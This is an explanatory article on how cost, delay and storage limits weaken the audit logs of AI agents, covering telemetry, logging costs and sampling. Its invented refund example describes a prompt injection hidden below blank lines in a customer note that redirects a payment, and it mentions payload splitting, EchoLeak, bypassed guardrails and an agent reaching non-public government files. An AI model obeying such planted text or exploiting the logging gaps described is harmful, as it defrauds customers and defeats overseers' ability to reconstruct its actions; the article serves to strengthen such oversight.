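# How cost, delay and storage limits weaken the audit logs of AI agents

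## What an agent audit log records and what it is for

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or the API (programming interface) of a payment service. An agent audit log is a record that the agent's operator keeps so that other people can later establish what happened. Businesses already use agents for work in which a mistake costs somebody money. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) lists refunds, account recovery and travel rebooking among the usual customer-service tasks. When such an agent goes wrong, the log may be the only evidence of how it happened. But a full log takes up storage, costs money and can slow the agent down, so operators have a reason to record less. A gap in the log can go unnoticed until somebody needs the missing part.

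### How an agent produces a record

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt a short definition from the programmer Simon Willison: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model itself only produces text. Everything else falls to the harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and usually writes its logs. (Other writers call it the runtime or the scaffolding.)

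Pirch and colleagues follow one request through the loop. The harness waits for an event, such as a message from a customer. It then builds the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, from the operator's settings, tool descriptions and whatever it has stored from earlier sessions. The harness starts a message list with the system prompt and the request, and passes the list to the model. If the model's response contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the list and passes the longer list back. The harness repeats this until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its step limit.

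In an invented example, a customer has returned a coat and a shop's agent has to refund her $180. The agent calls one tool to fetch the order, which includes her bank account, ending in 2207, and another to fetch the notes on her customer record. Somebody who broke into her shop account has left a note there. The note starts with a complaint about a late delivery. Below forty blank lines, where no employee would scroll, it says that refunds for this customer now go to an account ending in 9031. The agent calls the payment tool with $180 and the second account number. The tool returns "success", and the agent reports that it has refunded the customer. Security researchers call this kind of attack a prompt injection, in which text enters the model's input as data and works as a command.

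A run is one agent's work on one task, from first input to last action. The transcript is the ordered record of a run: its inputs, the reasoning where available, the tool calls and the tool results. The message list already contains most of the transcript, although the shop's staff may only ever see its last line. Anyone who opened the transcript of the refund would find the whole note, followed directly by a payment to the account that the note specified.

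A model can also leave records of how it arrived at an action. Its chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. In the refund run, this might include a remark that the notes give a newer account number. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). They never appear in the message list and are lost after the computation unless whoever runs the model saves them.

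### Telemetry and audit logs

Much of the software for recording agents grew out of tools for keeping online services running. Engineers collect telemetry to operate and debug a system, and it can be useful even when incomplete. Its units are the trace and the span. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, part of the documentation of an open standard for telemetry, describes a span as one timed step with a name, a start, an end and some attributes. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one request or, for an agent, one run. Every span includes the trace's identifier, and every span except the first also includes its parent's identifier. The trace of the refund would have one parent span for the run and child spans for the model calls and the three tool calls.

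A trace looks so much like a transcript that the AI developer Anthropic uses the two words as synonyms in its guidance on testing agents, but their contents can differ a good deal. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* set out which fields an agent's spans should have. Instrumentation should normally record the model's name and the token counts, but the system prompt and the chat history are opt-in. A shop that kept the defaults would get a trace of the refund that showed three tool calls, their durations and no errors. The trace would omit the customer note, which enters the chat history as a tool result.

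Telemetry software may also lose whole spans by design. According to OpenTelemetry, a telemetry library should by default neither block the application nor use unlimited memory. If the library can't meet those limits and keep all the data, users should be able to choose between keeping everything and dropping some data under heavy load, with a warning. Microsoft's *Delivery Guarantees of Dynamic Telemetry (and OpenTelemetry)*, a proposal open for comment, rules out any guarantee of delivery. Under the proposal, if the storage system locks up and the queues fill, the service should keep serving customers and drop the telemetry.

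This is fine for running a service. If the shop's agents make 10,000 refunds a day and the telemetry for 200 of them disappears at random, the average duration and the error rate barely change. But the $180 refund may be one of the 200, and an average can't replace the record of a specific event. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events" as a definition of *audit log*. An audit log therefore depends on both completeness, meaning that it contains every relevant event, and integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the events in it, and it can have one without the other.

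Some engineering teams build this difference into their systems. In a post published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), one team describes buffering its traces in memory and accepting their loss when the tracing service is unreachable, but writing every tool call to a separate append-only record. Sourcegraph, a software company, explains in *Audit log on top of structured logging* that it puts audit entries into the same stream as its ordinary logs and marks them so that sampling, which keeps only some records, never removes them. An audit log can therefore share a system with ordinary logs, as long as it has a rule about which entries nobody may drop.

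### What an investigator asks

Some weeks after the refund, the customer complains that her money never came. Several authors have listed what an investigator would then need to know. Their lists overlap heavily, and five questions cover most of what is on them.

| Question | Record that answers it | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| What was in the model's input? | The full message list for each model call, with the source of each item | The system prompt, the order and the entire customer note |
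| What did the agent do? | Every tool call with its arguments and result, including failed and blocked attempts | A payment of $180 to the account ending in 9031 |
| Which versions were running? | The exact model version, system prompt, tool descriptions and settings | The model that the provider served that day |
| On whose authority did the agent act? | The permission, as held by the system that issues permissions | A permission for refunds up to $200, perhaps with no limit on the destination |
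| What changed in the world? | The records of the affected system | The payment company's entry for the transfer |

The input is the easiest of these to lose, because it may not exist anywhere else. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for agents, points out that manipulated content may be present only before or during a run. The thief could delete the note an hour after the payment, and the shop would then need either its own copy of the text or a version number it could use to retrieve one. A partial copy may not be enough, because an attacker can split an instruction into pieces that each look harmless, and an investigator with only half of them might not see the attack. This technique, called payload splitting, was the most consistently effective one across the five models in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*.

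*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an action that appears in the log from one that an auditor can recover. Its example is a database call logged without the query or the data that came back. The paper also proves that leaving out a single field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the log holds. If the shop allows refunds only to the account on file, for instance, an auditor can't tell from a log that lacks the destination account whether the agent broke that rule. Blocked attempts matter for a related reason. In a log of successful calls alone, an agent that was stopped by a policy check and then got a payment through with altered details would look identical to one that paid at the first attempt.

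Operators often do not know which version of a model they ran. *The Agent Flight Recorder*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, explains that the model name in a request is usually an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model without notice. The post recommends recording the version that the provider returns.

The harness's own log is weak evidence for the last two questions, even if it is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one covering that email. The firm's policy requires such a permission, so this one email contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete. A click on "approve refund" could also be inadequate evidence of approval if the employee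 saw the amount but not the account number. Zhao adds that no record can establish what the person who clicked understood.

Confirming the state of the world also requires a source outside the log. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its transcript by reporting that a flight is booked, while the real outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In the refund case, "success" is true but incomplete. Only the payment company can confirm where the money went, and only a comparison with its records would expose a payment missing from the agent's log.

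It is harder to tell why the agent did it. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that worked much like the planted note. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose private data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a framework for tracing the causes of such incidents. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request or had identified them and complied anyway. The two failures probably need different fixes. To tell which occurred, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the chain of thought. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks developers to log an agent's reasoning, including the plans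 it rejected. This reasoning is imperfect evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues note, it does not always match the process that produced the action.

### Why rerunning the agent is no substitute

Engineers can often debug ordinary software without detailed logs, because running the same code on the same input usually reproduces the failure. This mostly does not work with an agent. The harness typically samples the model's output from a probability distribution, so the same input can lead to different actions. Suppose the model obeys the planted note in one run out of ten. An investigator who repeats the refund five times then has a 59 per cent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of never seeing the failure, and might well conclude that the note was harmless.

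A difference in one step can also affect later ones, because each tool result goes into the message list and each later step depends on the whole list. If the agent had paid first and fetched the notes second, the planted instruction would have arrived too late to redirect that payment. Pirch and colleagues likewise observe that one skill, a set of written instructions for a type of task, can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. Providers also change their models. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, concludes that running an agent again is a new experiment and reproduces nothing. A rerun can still show that a failure is possible, but only the log can show what happened in the original run.

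### Logging and monitoring

Logging creates a record, and monitoring means that a person or a program reads it, preferably in time to act. The team in the CNCF post has agents that run hundreds of sessions a day, too many for people to read, so a program checks each finished trace and flags loops, high costs and tool errors for a human. The refund run would pass all these checks because it made only three tool calls, all of them succeeded, and the cost was normal. Nobody would read its log until the customer complained.

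Detection lag is the time between an event and the start of an investigation into it, and it varies widely. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) contrasts two recent incidents. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and the team contained the incident within an hour. In the other case, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, but nobody notified the agency responsible, Services Australia, until 10 September. Someone may have known before then, so the detection lag may have been shorter than those twelve weeks. Even so, Services Australia would have needed records from June to check the incident itself after it was notified.

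### Five ways to lose the record

The shop could lack the evidence it needs for five reasons. It might keep the traces of only one run in twenty, and not those of the refund run (sampling). It might keep the run but cut every tool result after 500 characters, which preserves the complaint about the late delivery but loses some or all of the instruction below it (truncation). The customer might complain on day 45, when the shop has already deleted the logs because its retention window is 30 days. The shop might never have switched logging on for the refund agent, in which case its coverage, the share of its agent activity that it logs, was lower than its managers thought. Or the missing evidence might be something inside the model, such as its activations, that nobody captured. Any of these gaps can result from a wish to save money, time or storage, but also from a privacy rule, a design decision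 or an oversight, and the gap looks the same in the log whatever caused it.

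## What complete logging costs and why the cost argument persuades

The bill for an agent's log has several parts, and some cost thousands of times as much as others. A log service charges for taking in the data, making it searchable and storing it. Many operators also pay for a second model to score each trace. Finally, the operator has to pay for a person's time or a model's tokens to read the log. Most of these charges depend on how much text the harness writes.

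### How a log grows with the length of a run

*Token-Aware Logging*, from tianpan.co, estimates that a conventional API call produces a few hundred bytes of log data, while a single agent turn produces about a kilobyte of structured fields and 10 to 50 kilobytes of text.

Long runs can produce much larger logs because the harness sends the whole message list back to the model with every call. If the logging software saves the full input each time, it saves another copy of the system prompt and all earlier tool results.

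Suppose the fixed prompt has s tokens, each turn adds k tokens (the model's output and the tool's result), and the software saves the whole list at the end of each turn. The copy from turn i then contains s + k·i tokens, and n turns add up to

s·n + k·n(n+1)/2 tokens.

A log that stored the prompt once and then only each turn's new text would contain s + k·n tokens. The first formula has an n² term because the log ends up with n copies of the first turn's text, n−1 copies of the second turn's, and so on.

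In a run of 100 turns, with a 10,000-token prompt and 2,000 new tokens per turn, a log that repeats the full context at every turn contains 11.1 million tokens, of which 1 million are copies of the prompt. A log that records each token once contains 210,000. Anthropic's *Pricing* equates a token with roughly four characters of English, so the logs take up about 44 MB and 0.84 MB. If the run takes 200 turns, the repetitive log almost quadruples, to 42.2 million tokens, while the other roughly doubles.

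According to tianpan.co, most agent frameworks record both the user's turn and the underlying call to the model provider, so the trace contains the same prompt twice and the 44 MB becomes 89 MB. The log grows with the square of the run's length only if someone has turned on content recording and the software copies the full input at every call. Many operators never see this growth. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the chat history by default, and a harness that saves the message list once, at the end of the run, writes 0.84 MB.

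### The price of a million runs

A million runs like this one produce 44,400 GB of repetitive log, or 840 GB without the copies.

Object storage, which keeps files without indexing their contents, is the cheapest option for either log. At the $0.015 per gigabyte per month listed in Cloudflare's *Pricing*, the larger log would cost about $8,000 a year and the smaller about $150. Archive storage is cheaper still. At the rate in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, about $0.0012 per gibibyte per month, the smaller log would cost under a dollar a month.

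A managed log service makes the data searchable and charges mainly for taking it in. For CloudWatch, Amazon's log service, AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Costs* gives $0.50 per gigabyte for ingestion and $0.03 per gigabyte per month for storage, so a year of storage costs less than ingestion. Other list prices are lower. Dynatrace's *Pricing you can trust* lists $0.20 per gibibyte, and Datadog, another monitoring company, charges $0.10 per gigabyte plus $1.70 or more per million entries that it indexes for 15 days. Datadog's *Pricing* applies the ingestion fee to uncompressed gigabytes, so the customer pays in full for all hundred copies of the prompt, even though repeated text compresses extremely well.

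Some tracing services charge by the number of model calls, however long each call's input is. Datadog's *LLM Observability*, for example, costs $160 a month for 100,000 calls. At that rate, the 100 million calls in a million runs cost $160,000, and removing the copies saves no money.

The model calls cost far more. This estimate assumes that 500 of the 2,000 new tokens per turn are the model's output and that the harness uses caching, in which the provider stores input it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. On Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens, $5 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. One run then costs $4.18, made up of $1.00 for output, $1.04 for cache writes and $2.14 for cache reads. Without caching it would cost about $45. With the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the company's usual surcharge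 for cache writes, the same run costs about $6.20.

| Charge for a million runs | Whole message list saved each turn | New text only |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage for a year | $7,992 | $151 |
| Log service: ingestion at $0.50 per GB | $22,200 | $420 |
| Log service: storage for a year, before compression | $15,984 | $302 |
| Tracing service that charges per model call | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Model calls, Claude Opus 5.5 with caching | $4.18 million | $4.18 million |

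Ingesting the complete text into CloudWatch and keeping it for a year therefore adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of the model calls, even with every copy included, and less than 0.02 per cent without the copies.

Reading logs costs far more than ingesting or searching them. CloudWatch charges half a cent per gigabyte scanned, so one search of the smaller log costs about $4. But one run of 210,000 tokens is about 157,000 words, which would take a person about ten hours to read. Claude Opus 5.5 could read it for $0.84, or $0.42 at the discounted rate for work that can wait. Reading all million runs would therefore cost at least $420,000, a thousand times the cost of ingesting the same text. One real investigation spent roughly $400,000 on reading transcripts.

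### Can telemetry cost more than the model?

Sentry sells error tracking and tracing, and its documentation page *Sampling Strategies* advises customers to record every agent run. It argues that dropping traces to save money makes no sense when the model calls behind them cost "orders of magnitude more". But *Token-Aware Logging*, a post on the blog tianpan.co, describes a team whose telemetry cost three times as much as the model calls it recorded. *Agent Trace Sampling*, on the same blog, describes a team whose tracing bill rose from $12,000 in November to $81,000 in March, overtaking its spending on inference (running the model).

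None of this is strong evidence. The blog doesn't name the two teams or break down their bills. Sentry gives no figures and has an interest in customers sending it more traces. But list prices allow a rough check.

The volume of text can hardly explain a threefold bill. The cheapest tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 are those read from the cache, at $0.20 per million. A million tokens is about 4 MB, so cached reading costs about $50 per gigabyte, a hundred times what CloudWatch charges to ingest a gigabyte. The software would have to log each token 300 times every time the model read it for ingestion to cost three times as much as the reading.

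How the vendor charges matters more, especially when the calls are short and the model is cheap. *Token-Aware Logging* cites a modeled customer-support bot that handles 10,000 conversations a day, with 200,000 model calls and 400 million tokens. Running it on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model priced at $1 per million input tokens, would cost about $400 a day if nearly all the tokens were input and the bot used no caching. CloudWatch would charge 80 cents to ingest the resulting 1.6 GB of text, while Datadog's tracing product would cost $320 at its entry rate of $0.0016 per call.

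A judge, a second model that scores the first one's work, costs another $400 a day if it scores every call and processes the same text at the same price. Datadog also bills for the judge's calls, which adds $320. This brings the telemetry budget to $1,040 a day, 2.6 times the cost of the bot. The blog's threefold figure is therefore plausible for a cheap agent, and the post says that its team's agents cost only a few cents a run and that a judge scored every captured trace.

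Long runs can produce a worse ratio. Suppose a judge scored each of the 100 calls in the earlier example, with the full input each time and no caching. It would process 11.1 million tokens for $44, more than ten times the $4.18 cost of the run itself. *Token-Aware Logging* also mentions an AI lead whose evaluation cost ten times as much as the agent, which the post attributes to running the judge on every captured trace.

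Sentry's statement and the blog's anecdote can both be true because they count different things. Sentry compares the cost of model calls with the cost of the trace data it ingests, while the blog's team included everything in its telemetry budget, even the judge. The difference matters for an audit log because a judge's score is an opinion about a run, which the operator could obtain later from the transcript. A team that stops scoring nine runs in ten may notice some problems later, but it loses no evidence of what its agents did.

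According to both posts, teams that add AI workloads to an existing monitoring service commonly report that their bills rise by 40 to 200 per cent. This figure is easy to misread because it compares the new monitoring bill with the old one. A manager would notice such an increase, but it might still be tiny next to the bill for inference.

### Delay, and what a crash destroys

Recording also takes time. A harness can write each event to durable storage, which survives a crash, before it starts the next step (synchronous writing). Or it can collect events in memory and send them to storage in batches while the agent keeps working (buffered writing).

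LangChain's *Durable execution* describes a version of this choice in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. LangGraph saves checkpoints of an agent's state so that the agent can resume after an interruption. Checkpoints are not audit logs, but they involve the same trade-off. In "sync" mode, LangGraph writes each checkpoint before the next step starts. In "async" mode, it writes the checkpoint while the next step runs, with a small risk that a crash prevents the write. In "exit" mode, the fastest, it writes only when the run ends or pauses for a person, so a crash mid-run leaves no intermediate state saved.

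LangChain warns of "some performance overhead" in sync mode without giving a number. The overhead is probably small for most agents. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report on the launch of Claude Opus 5, lists an output speed of 52.8 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token turn takes 9.5 seconds, and the 100 turns of the earlier example take almost 16 minutes, excluding tool time. If the harness makes two durable writes per turn, one before the tool call and one after it, and each takes 10 milliseconds, the writes add 2 seconds to the run, or 0.2 per cent. Ten milliseconds is a reasonable assumption for a database in the same data centre. If each write takes 100 milliseconds because the service is distant, they add 20 seconds, or about 2 per cent.

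The same writes add proportionally more delay when an agent's steps are very short. A step of 20 tokens takes 0.38 seconds, and two slow writes lengthen it by half, which somebody talking to an agent on the phone might notice.

The stronger objection to synchronous writing is that the agent has to wait for the log, so it stops when the log service is down. Losing an hour of traces usually causes a shop no problems, but customers get angry if it can't make refunds for an hour. The engineering team in the CNCF post accepts losing traces, and it can do so partly because it has a separate audit record.

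When a process dies, buffered writing loses the latest events, which were still in memory and may include the cause of the crash. If an agent deletes a directory that its own harness needs, for example, the delete command may well still be in the buffer. Larger buffers lose more events. *Agent Trace Sampling* describes collectors that hold every span for 30 to 90 seconds to see how a run ended before deciding whether to keep it. If a collector crashes, it loses every span it was holding, including the errors it would have kept. For the shop with 10,000 refunds a day, 90 seconds of spans covers about ten refunds.

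Synchronous writing can also leave a gap if the harness writes only between steps. *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution*, a post by Restate, which sells an alternative, gives the example of a tool that calls an API, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process crashes after the email, the last checkpoint contains neither of the first two actions, and a restart repeats both. In the refund case, this could mean two payments of $180 and a log with only one. Logging each call before making it narrows the gap. The log might then contain a payment without a result, but an investigator would know to ask the payment company about it.

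### The argument for recording less

Operators who cut their logs have a reasonable argument. Nobody reads most of what they store. The team with the threefold bill was paying mainly for fields that no one had looked at in months, and the engineers in the CNCF post review only the sessions that a program has flagged. Operators pay for storage every month to prepare for a serious incident that may never happen. The bill can also rise suddenly. Datadog's *Log Management Billing* explains that customers commit to a monthly number of indexed log entries and pay a 50 per cent premium on any excess, and that the number can spike when something goes wrong. A bigger log also doesn't guarantee an answer. When a fault reached customers of the team that was paying $81,000, the trace that contained it was hard to find among twenty million successful spans.

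There is some evidence that prices determine what operators keep. An AWS Compute Blog post announced lower prices for logs from Lambda, Amazon's service for running code without managing servers. In the post's example, the cost of 60 TB of logs a month falls from $30,000 to $12,500. According to the post, this lets customers maintain comprehensive logging that "previously may have been cost-prohibitive". The "may" shows that Amazon is guessing about its customers, but a seller has little reason to advertise that its old price put people off.

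The argument can be written as a test. Let c be the extra cost of keeping a run's full record, p the chance that somebody will have to investigate the run, d the chance that the full record settles a question that a thinner one would leave open, and L the loss that the answer would prevent. Keeping the full record pays if

p·d·L > c.

Suppose one run in 100,000 leads to an investigation, and the full record provides an otherwise unavailable answer in half of those. That is one answer per 200,000 runs, so each answer has to be worth at least 200,000 times c, the cost per run. In the 100-turn example, storing only the new text in CloudWatch for a year costs about $0.0007 per run, so the record is worth keeping if an answer is worth more than about $145. Storing all the copies raises c to $0.038 and the threshold to about $7,600. The threshold is $32,000 for a tracing service at $0.16 per run,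 and $84,000 for having Claude Opus 5.5 read every run at $0.42.

So the test can justify dropping the copies, the tracing product or the judge, and still favour keeping the text. An operator who sees only one line for "observability" in the budget can easily miss this and cut the cheapest part along with the rest. For agents whose mistakes cost almost nothing, such as one that suggests titles for internal documents, the test may come out against even the cheap record, and reasonably so. (Privacy is a separate reason for keeping less, and c does not include it.)

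The estimates of p and d may be too low. Operators know p only from the incidents they have discovered, and those with thin logs discover fewer. Low values of d tend to come from debugging. According to tianpan.co, engineers rarely need the text of a prompt to fix a failure. That may well be true of a fault that will recur, but in the refund case the log may hold the only surviving copy of the note that redirected the money. The team with the twenty million spans did not know which trace to look for, whereas a customer's complaint comes with a name and a date that narrow the search.

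L is even harder to estimate, because much of the loss falls on other people. The customer has lost $180. If the shop can't tell what happened and rejects her complaint, the missing log costs the shop nothing. A full record could even make the shop worse off by proving that its agent was at fault. Likewise, if somebody else's agent enters a government agency's portal, the agency has to pay to find out what the agent took, but has no say in what the agent's operator records. A test that counts only the operator's own losses will therefore justify less logging than one that counts everybody's.

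The same split exists inside companies, where the platform team usually pays for the logs, but the security team or the lawyers need them after an incident. *Token-Aware Logging* recommends that the team that ships an agent also own its trace bill, and calls this the only arrangement that reliably leads to sensible decisions about what to keep. It would probably prevent the kind of waste the post describes, where a judge runs up costs in a budget that nobody compares with the agent's. But a team that pays for the logs and isn't responsible for the investigation sees c every month and may never see L.

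## Sampling: recording only some agent runs

Sampling is a simple way to reduce logging costs. Engineers of large web services developed it long before AI agents existed, and it works well for their purposes.

### Google's Dapper and the mathematics of averages

The best-known early example is Dapper, Google's system for following requests through its data centres. One web search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer might not know which service was slowing searches down. Dapper recorded requests as traces, each of which was a tree of spans. Its first production version kept an average of one trace in 1,024 (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010, *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*).

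Sigelman and colleagues give both delay and storage as reasons for sampling. When they traced every request on a web search cluster, average latency rose by 16.3 per cent. When they traced one request in 16, it rose by 2.1 per cent, which was within the experimental error. Even with sampling, their tracing system, Dapper, produced more than a terabyte of traces a day, and its users wanted to keep them for at least two weeks. The team therefore sampled the traces again before writing them to the central store.

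They defend such low rates by arguing that in a busy service, a notable pattern that appears once "will surface thousands of times". At a rate of one trace per 1,024 requests, a pattern that occurs 5,000 times has a 99.2 per cent chance of leaving at least one trace. But they add that a service with only a few dozen requests per second can trace them all.

Sampling also preserves totals and averages. Coehlo, Merchant and Stokely (2012), in *Uncertainty in Aggregate Metrics from Sampled Distributed Traces*, explain that if Dapper keeps a record with probability p, counting that record as 1/p records gives an unbiased estimate of the total. If N requests were slow and the software independently keeps each with probability p, the estimate is right on average and has a standard deviation of

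√(N(1−p)/p).

At a sampling rate of p = 1 per cent, an estimate of 500,000 slow requests is typically off by about 7,000, or 1.4 per cent, and an estimate of 500 by about 220, or 44 per cent. If there was only one slow request, the estimate is 0 in 99 per cent of cases and 100 in the other 1 per cent. When the sample is small, even a large change in an estimate can be due to chance. In one of Coehlo and colleagues' examples, the estimated disk activity for a set of data rose about 300-fold in a day, but the increase was not statistically significant.

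An auditor can use a random sample too, as long as the question is about a rate. If the shop drew 299 refunds at random and all of them had gone to the account on file, an auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all refunds had gone elsewhere. But if the shop issues 10,000 refunds a day, almost 100 of them could still be stolen.

### The odds of keeping one run

An investigation usually starts from a particular run, and the probability that the run's record was kept equals the sampling rate. A shop that samples 1 per cent of its runs therefore has a one in a hundred chance of holding the trace of the $180 refund.

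If the same thing happens k times, the shop loses every trace of it with probability (1−p)^k. At least one trace therefore survives with probability

1 − (1−p)^k.

| Sampling rate | Occurrences for an even chance of one trace | Occurrences for a 95 per cent chance | Chance of keeping three separate traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 1 in 8 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 1 in 8,000 |
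| 1% | 69 | 299 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 1 in a billion |

If the shop records 1 per cent of runs, thieves could redirect 69 refunds, worth $12,420, before it had an even chance of having a trace of even one. The chance would reach 95 per cent only after 299 refunds, worth $53,820. The shop would then have about three traces on average, and the other 296 customers would have no record of what happened to their money.

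The last column of the table covers tasks that pass through several agents. If m agents each write their own trace and the software keeps each trace independently with probability p, it keeps the whole chain with probability p^m. At a 90 per cent sampling rate, it keeps all the traces from a ten-agent chain only 35 per cent of the time. An attack on the AI platform Hugging Face involved roughly 700 agents, and a 1 per cent sample would have kept the records of about seven.

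The usual remedy is to give the whole chain one trace ID and use that ID to decide whether to record it, which raises the chance of recording the whole chain from p^m to p. This requires every agent to pass the ID on, and it doesn't help with runs that start separately. If one agent changed the customer's bank details on Monday and another paid the refund on Thursday, the two runs would have different IDs. At a sampling rate of 1 per cent, the shop would hold both traces one time in 10,000. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with requests that delay one another in a queue, because independent sampling almost never captures all the requests involved.

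### Head sampling

With head sampling, the software decides at or near the start of a trace whether to keep it. In the most common form, it turns the trace ID into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the trace if the number is below the sampling rate p. Every service that applies this rule to the same ID gets the same result, so the trace is either complete or absent.

Head sampling needs no memory and no information about the run. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* lists simplicity and efficiency as its advantages, and the inability to use data from the whole trace as its main drawback. Head sampling alone therefore can't guarantee that the operator keeps every trace with an error. At a sampling rate of 10 per cent, it discards nine in ten failed runs, the same share as for successful runs.

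A trace may be missing because a developer kept a default or copied an example setting, not because anyone weighed the cost. OpenTelemetry's software keeps every trace by default, according to Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, but the page opens with a quick-start setting of 10 per cent, which a developer might copy. Zhang, Xie and colleagues report that Jaeger, another tracing system, sampled 0.1 per cent of traces by default.

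Sentry explains that head sampling can also decide whether to keep a trace before the agent makes its first model call. In web applications, an agent often runs as part of handling a web request, and the trace starts with the request. Sentry's solution is to list the web addresses that start agents and keep all of their traces. Its sample code keeps 20 per cent of traces from most other traffic. At that rate, if a developer later put the refund agent at a new address and forgot to update the list, the shop would lose four in five of the agent's traces.

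### Tail sampling

Tail sampling selects which traces to keep after collecting their spans. An intermediate program called a collector groups incoming spans by trace ID, holds them in memory for a set time, then applies the operator's rules. pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), the manual for OpenTelemetry's version, lists rules based on error status, duration, number of spans and the value of any attribute, as well as a rule that keeps a random percentage. The collector keeps a trace if at least one rule selects it and no rule excludes it.

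Tail sampling requires all spans of a trace to reach the same collector, which needs enough memory to hold them. OpenTelemetry warns that this can take dozens or hundreds of machines, and that an overloaded tail sampler may have to switch to cruder methods. Tail sampling also saves less than head sampling, because the application still has to generate and send every span.

By default, OpenTelemetry's collector waits 30 seconds before deciding whether to keep a trace, and it holds up to 50,000 traces in memory. These settings suit web requests, which usually finish within seconds. The 100-turn run from the cost example takes almost 16 minutes, so the collector has received only about three turns when it decides. If the agent does something wrong in turn 60, the decision can't take it into account. The collector can store its decisions and apply them to spans that arrive after a trace has left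 memory, but this feature is off by default. Without it, the collector may decide again on the later spans and keep only a fragment of the run.

The operator can set a longer wait. With 10,000 such runs spread over a day, about 110 would be in progress at any time, and their text would take up less than 100 MB of memory, or about 5 GB if every turn repeated the full context. A shop could manage that. At the full 50,000 traces, the text would need 42 GB, or 2.2 TB with the repeated context. To protect the collector, an operator can set a maximum trace size, and the collector immediately drops any trace that exceeds it. An agent that got stuck or ran out of control could easily exceed that limit.

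Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested sampling under load on a system they built of 93 services, modelled on data from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They marked 1 per cent of requests as the rare cases that an engineer would want. Head sampling at 1 per cent caught about 1 per cent of them. Tail sampling caught nearly all of them at 1,000 requests a second, but only 71 per cent at 2,000 and 28 per cent at 3,000, because spans got lost on the way to the overloaded collector. Making the services wait for the collector saved more traces but cut peak throughput by 42 per cent.

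### Failures that raise no error

In that experiment, the researchers had marked the rare cases, so the tail sampler only had to check for the mark. A real failure has no such mark, so the operator has to write a rule that recognises it. Rules for errors, delays and high costs would all miss the refund run, and the sampler would keep it only if it happened to fall within the random percentage.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a way to estimate how often this might happen. They injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications and recorded 25 faulty runs of each type. Only two types, a failed tool and a timeout between agents, are designed to leave an error status. Two more appear as delays, and rules for repeated calls or unusually large outputs might catch another two. The other four are a call to the wrong tool, a task sent to the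 wrong agent, a corrupted tool result and a bypassed guardrail (a check that should have blocked the request). When a guardrail is bypassed, the trace records that the request passed the check. Five models tried to diagnose the faults, and each listed the bypassed guardrail among its top three guesses in at most one of its 25 runs.

Suppose an operator keeps every trace with an error or a long delay, plus 5 per cent of the rest. If each fault leaves only its intended signal, the operator keeps 100 of the 250 faulty runs by rule and 7 or 8 by chance, about 43 per cent in total. The proportion in practice could be very different, because the benchmark gives each type of fault equal weight. About 93 per cent of the failures kept would have an error or a long delay, against 40 per cent of the original failures, so the operator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the rules catch nearly all failures.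 Counting each randomly kept trace as 20 would correct this share, but only if someone recognised those 7 or 8 runs as failures even though they had no error or long delay.

Such failures also occur without deliberate injection. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures among 1,030 coding-agent runs, all of which had passed the first two levels of checks. The researchers chose tasks to find varied failures, so 17 per cent is not an estimate of the usual rate. In the production system that *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines, a summary function counted checks that returned "fail" but ignored those that crashed with "error", then reported that everything was in order. A sampler that relied on the summary would have discarded those runs as healthy.

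Sometimes the trace contains no evidence of a failure. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with tools that return a success status and a wrong answer, for example because they ignored a filter. Its solution is for the harness to make extra queries. Suppose a customer has 40 orders and the agent requests the number she returned. The harness also requests the number she did not return and the total. The first two numbers should add up to the third, but a tool that ignores the filter returns 40 each time, so the check fails. A sampler that reads only the agent's original call has no other results to compare it with.

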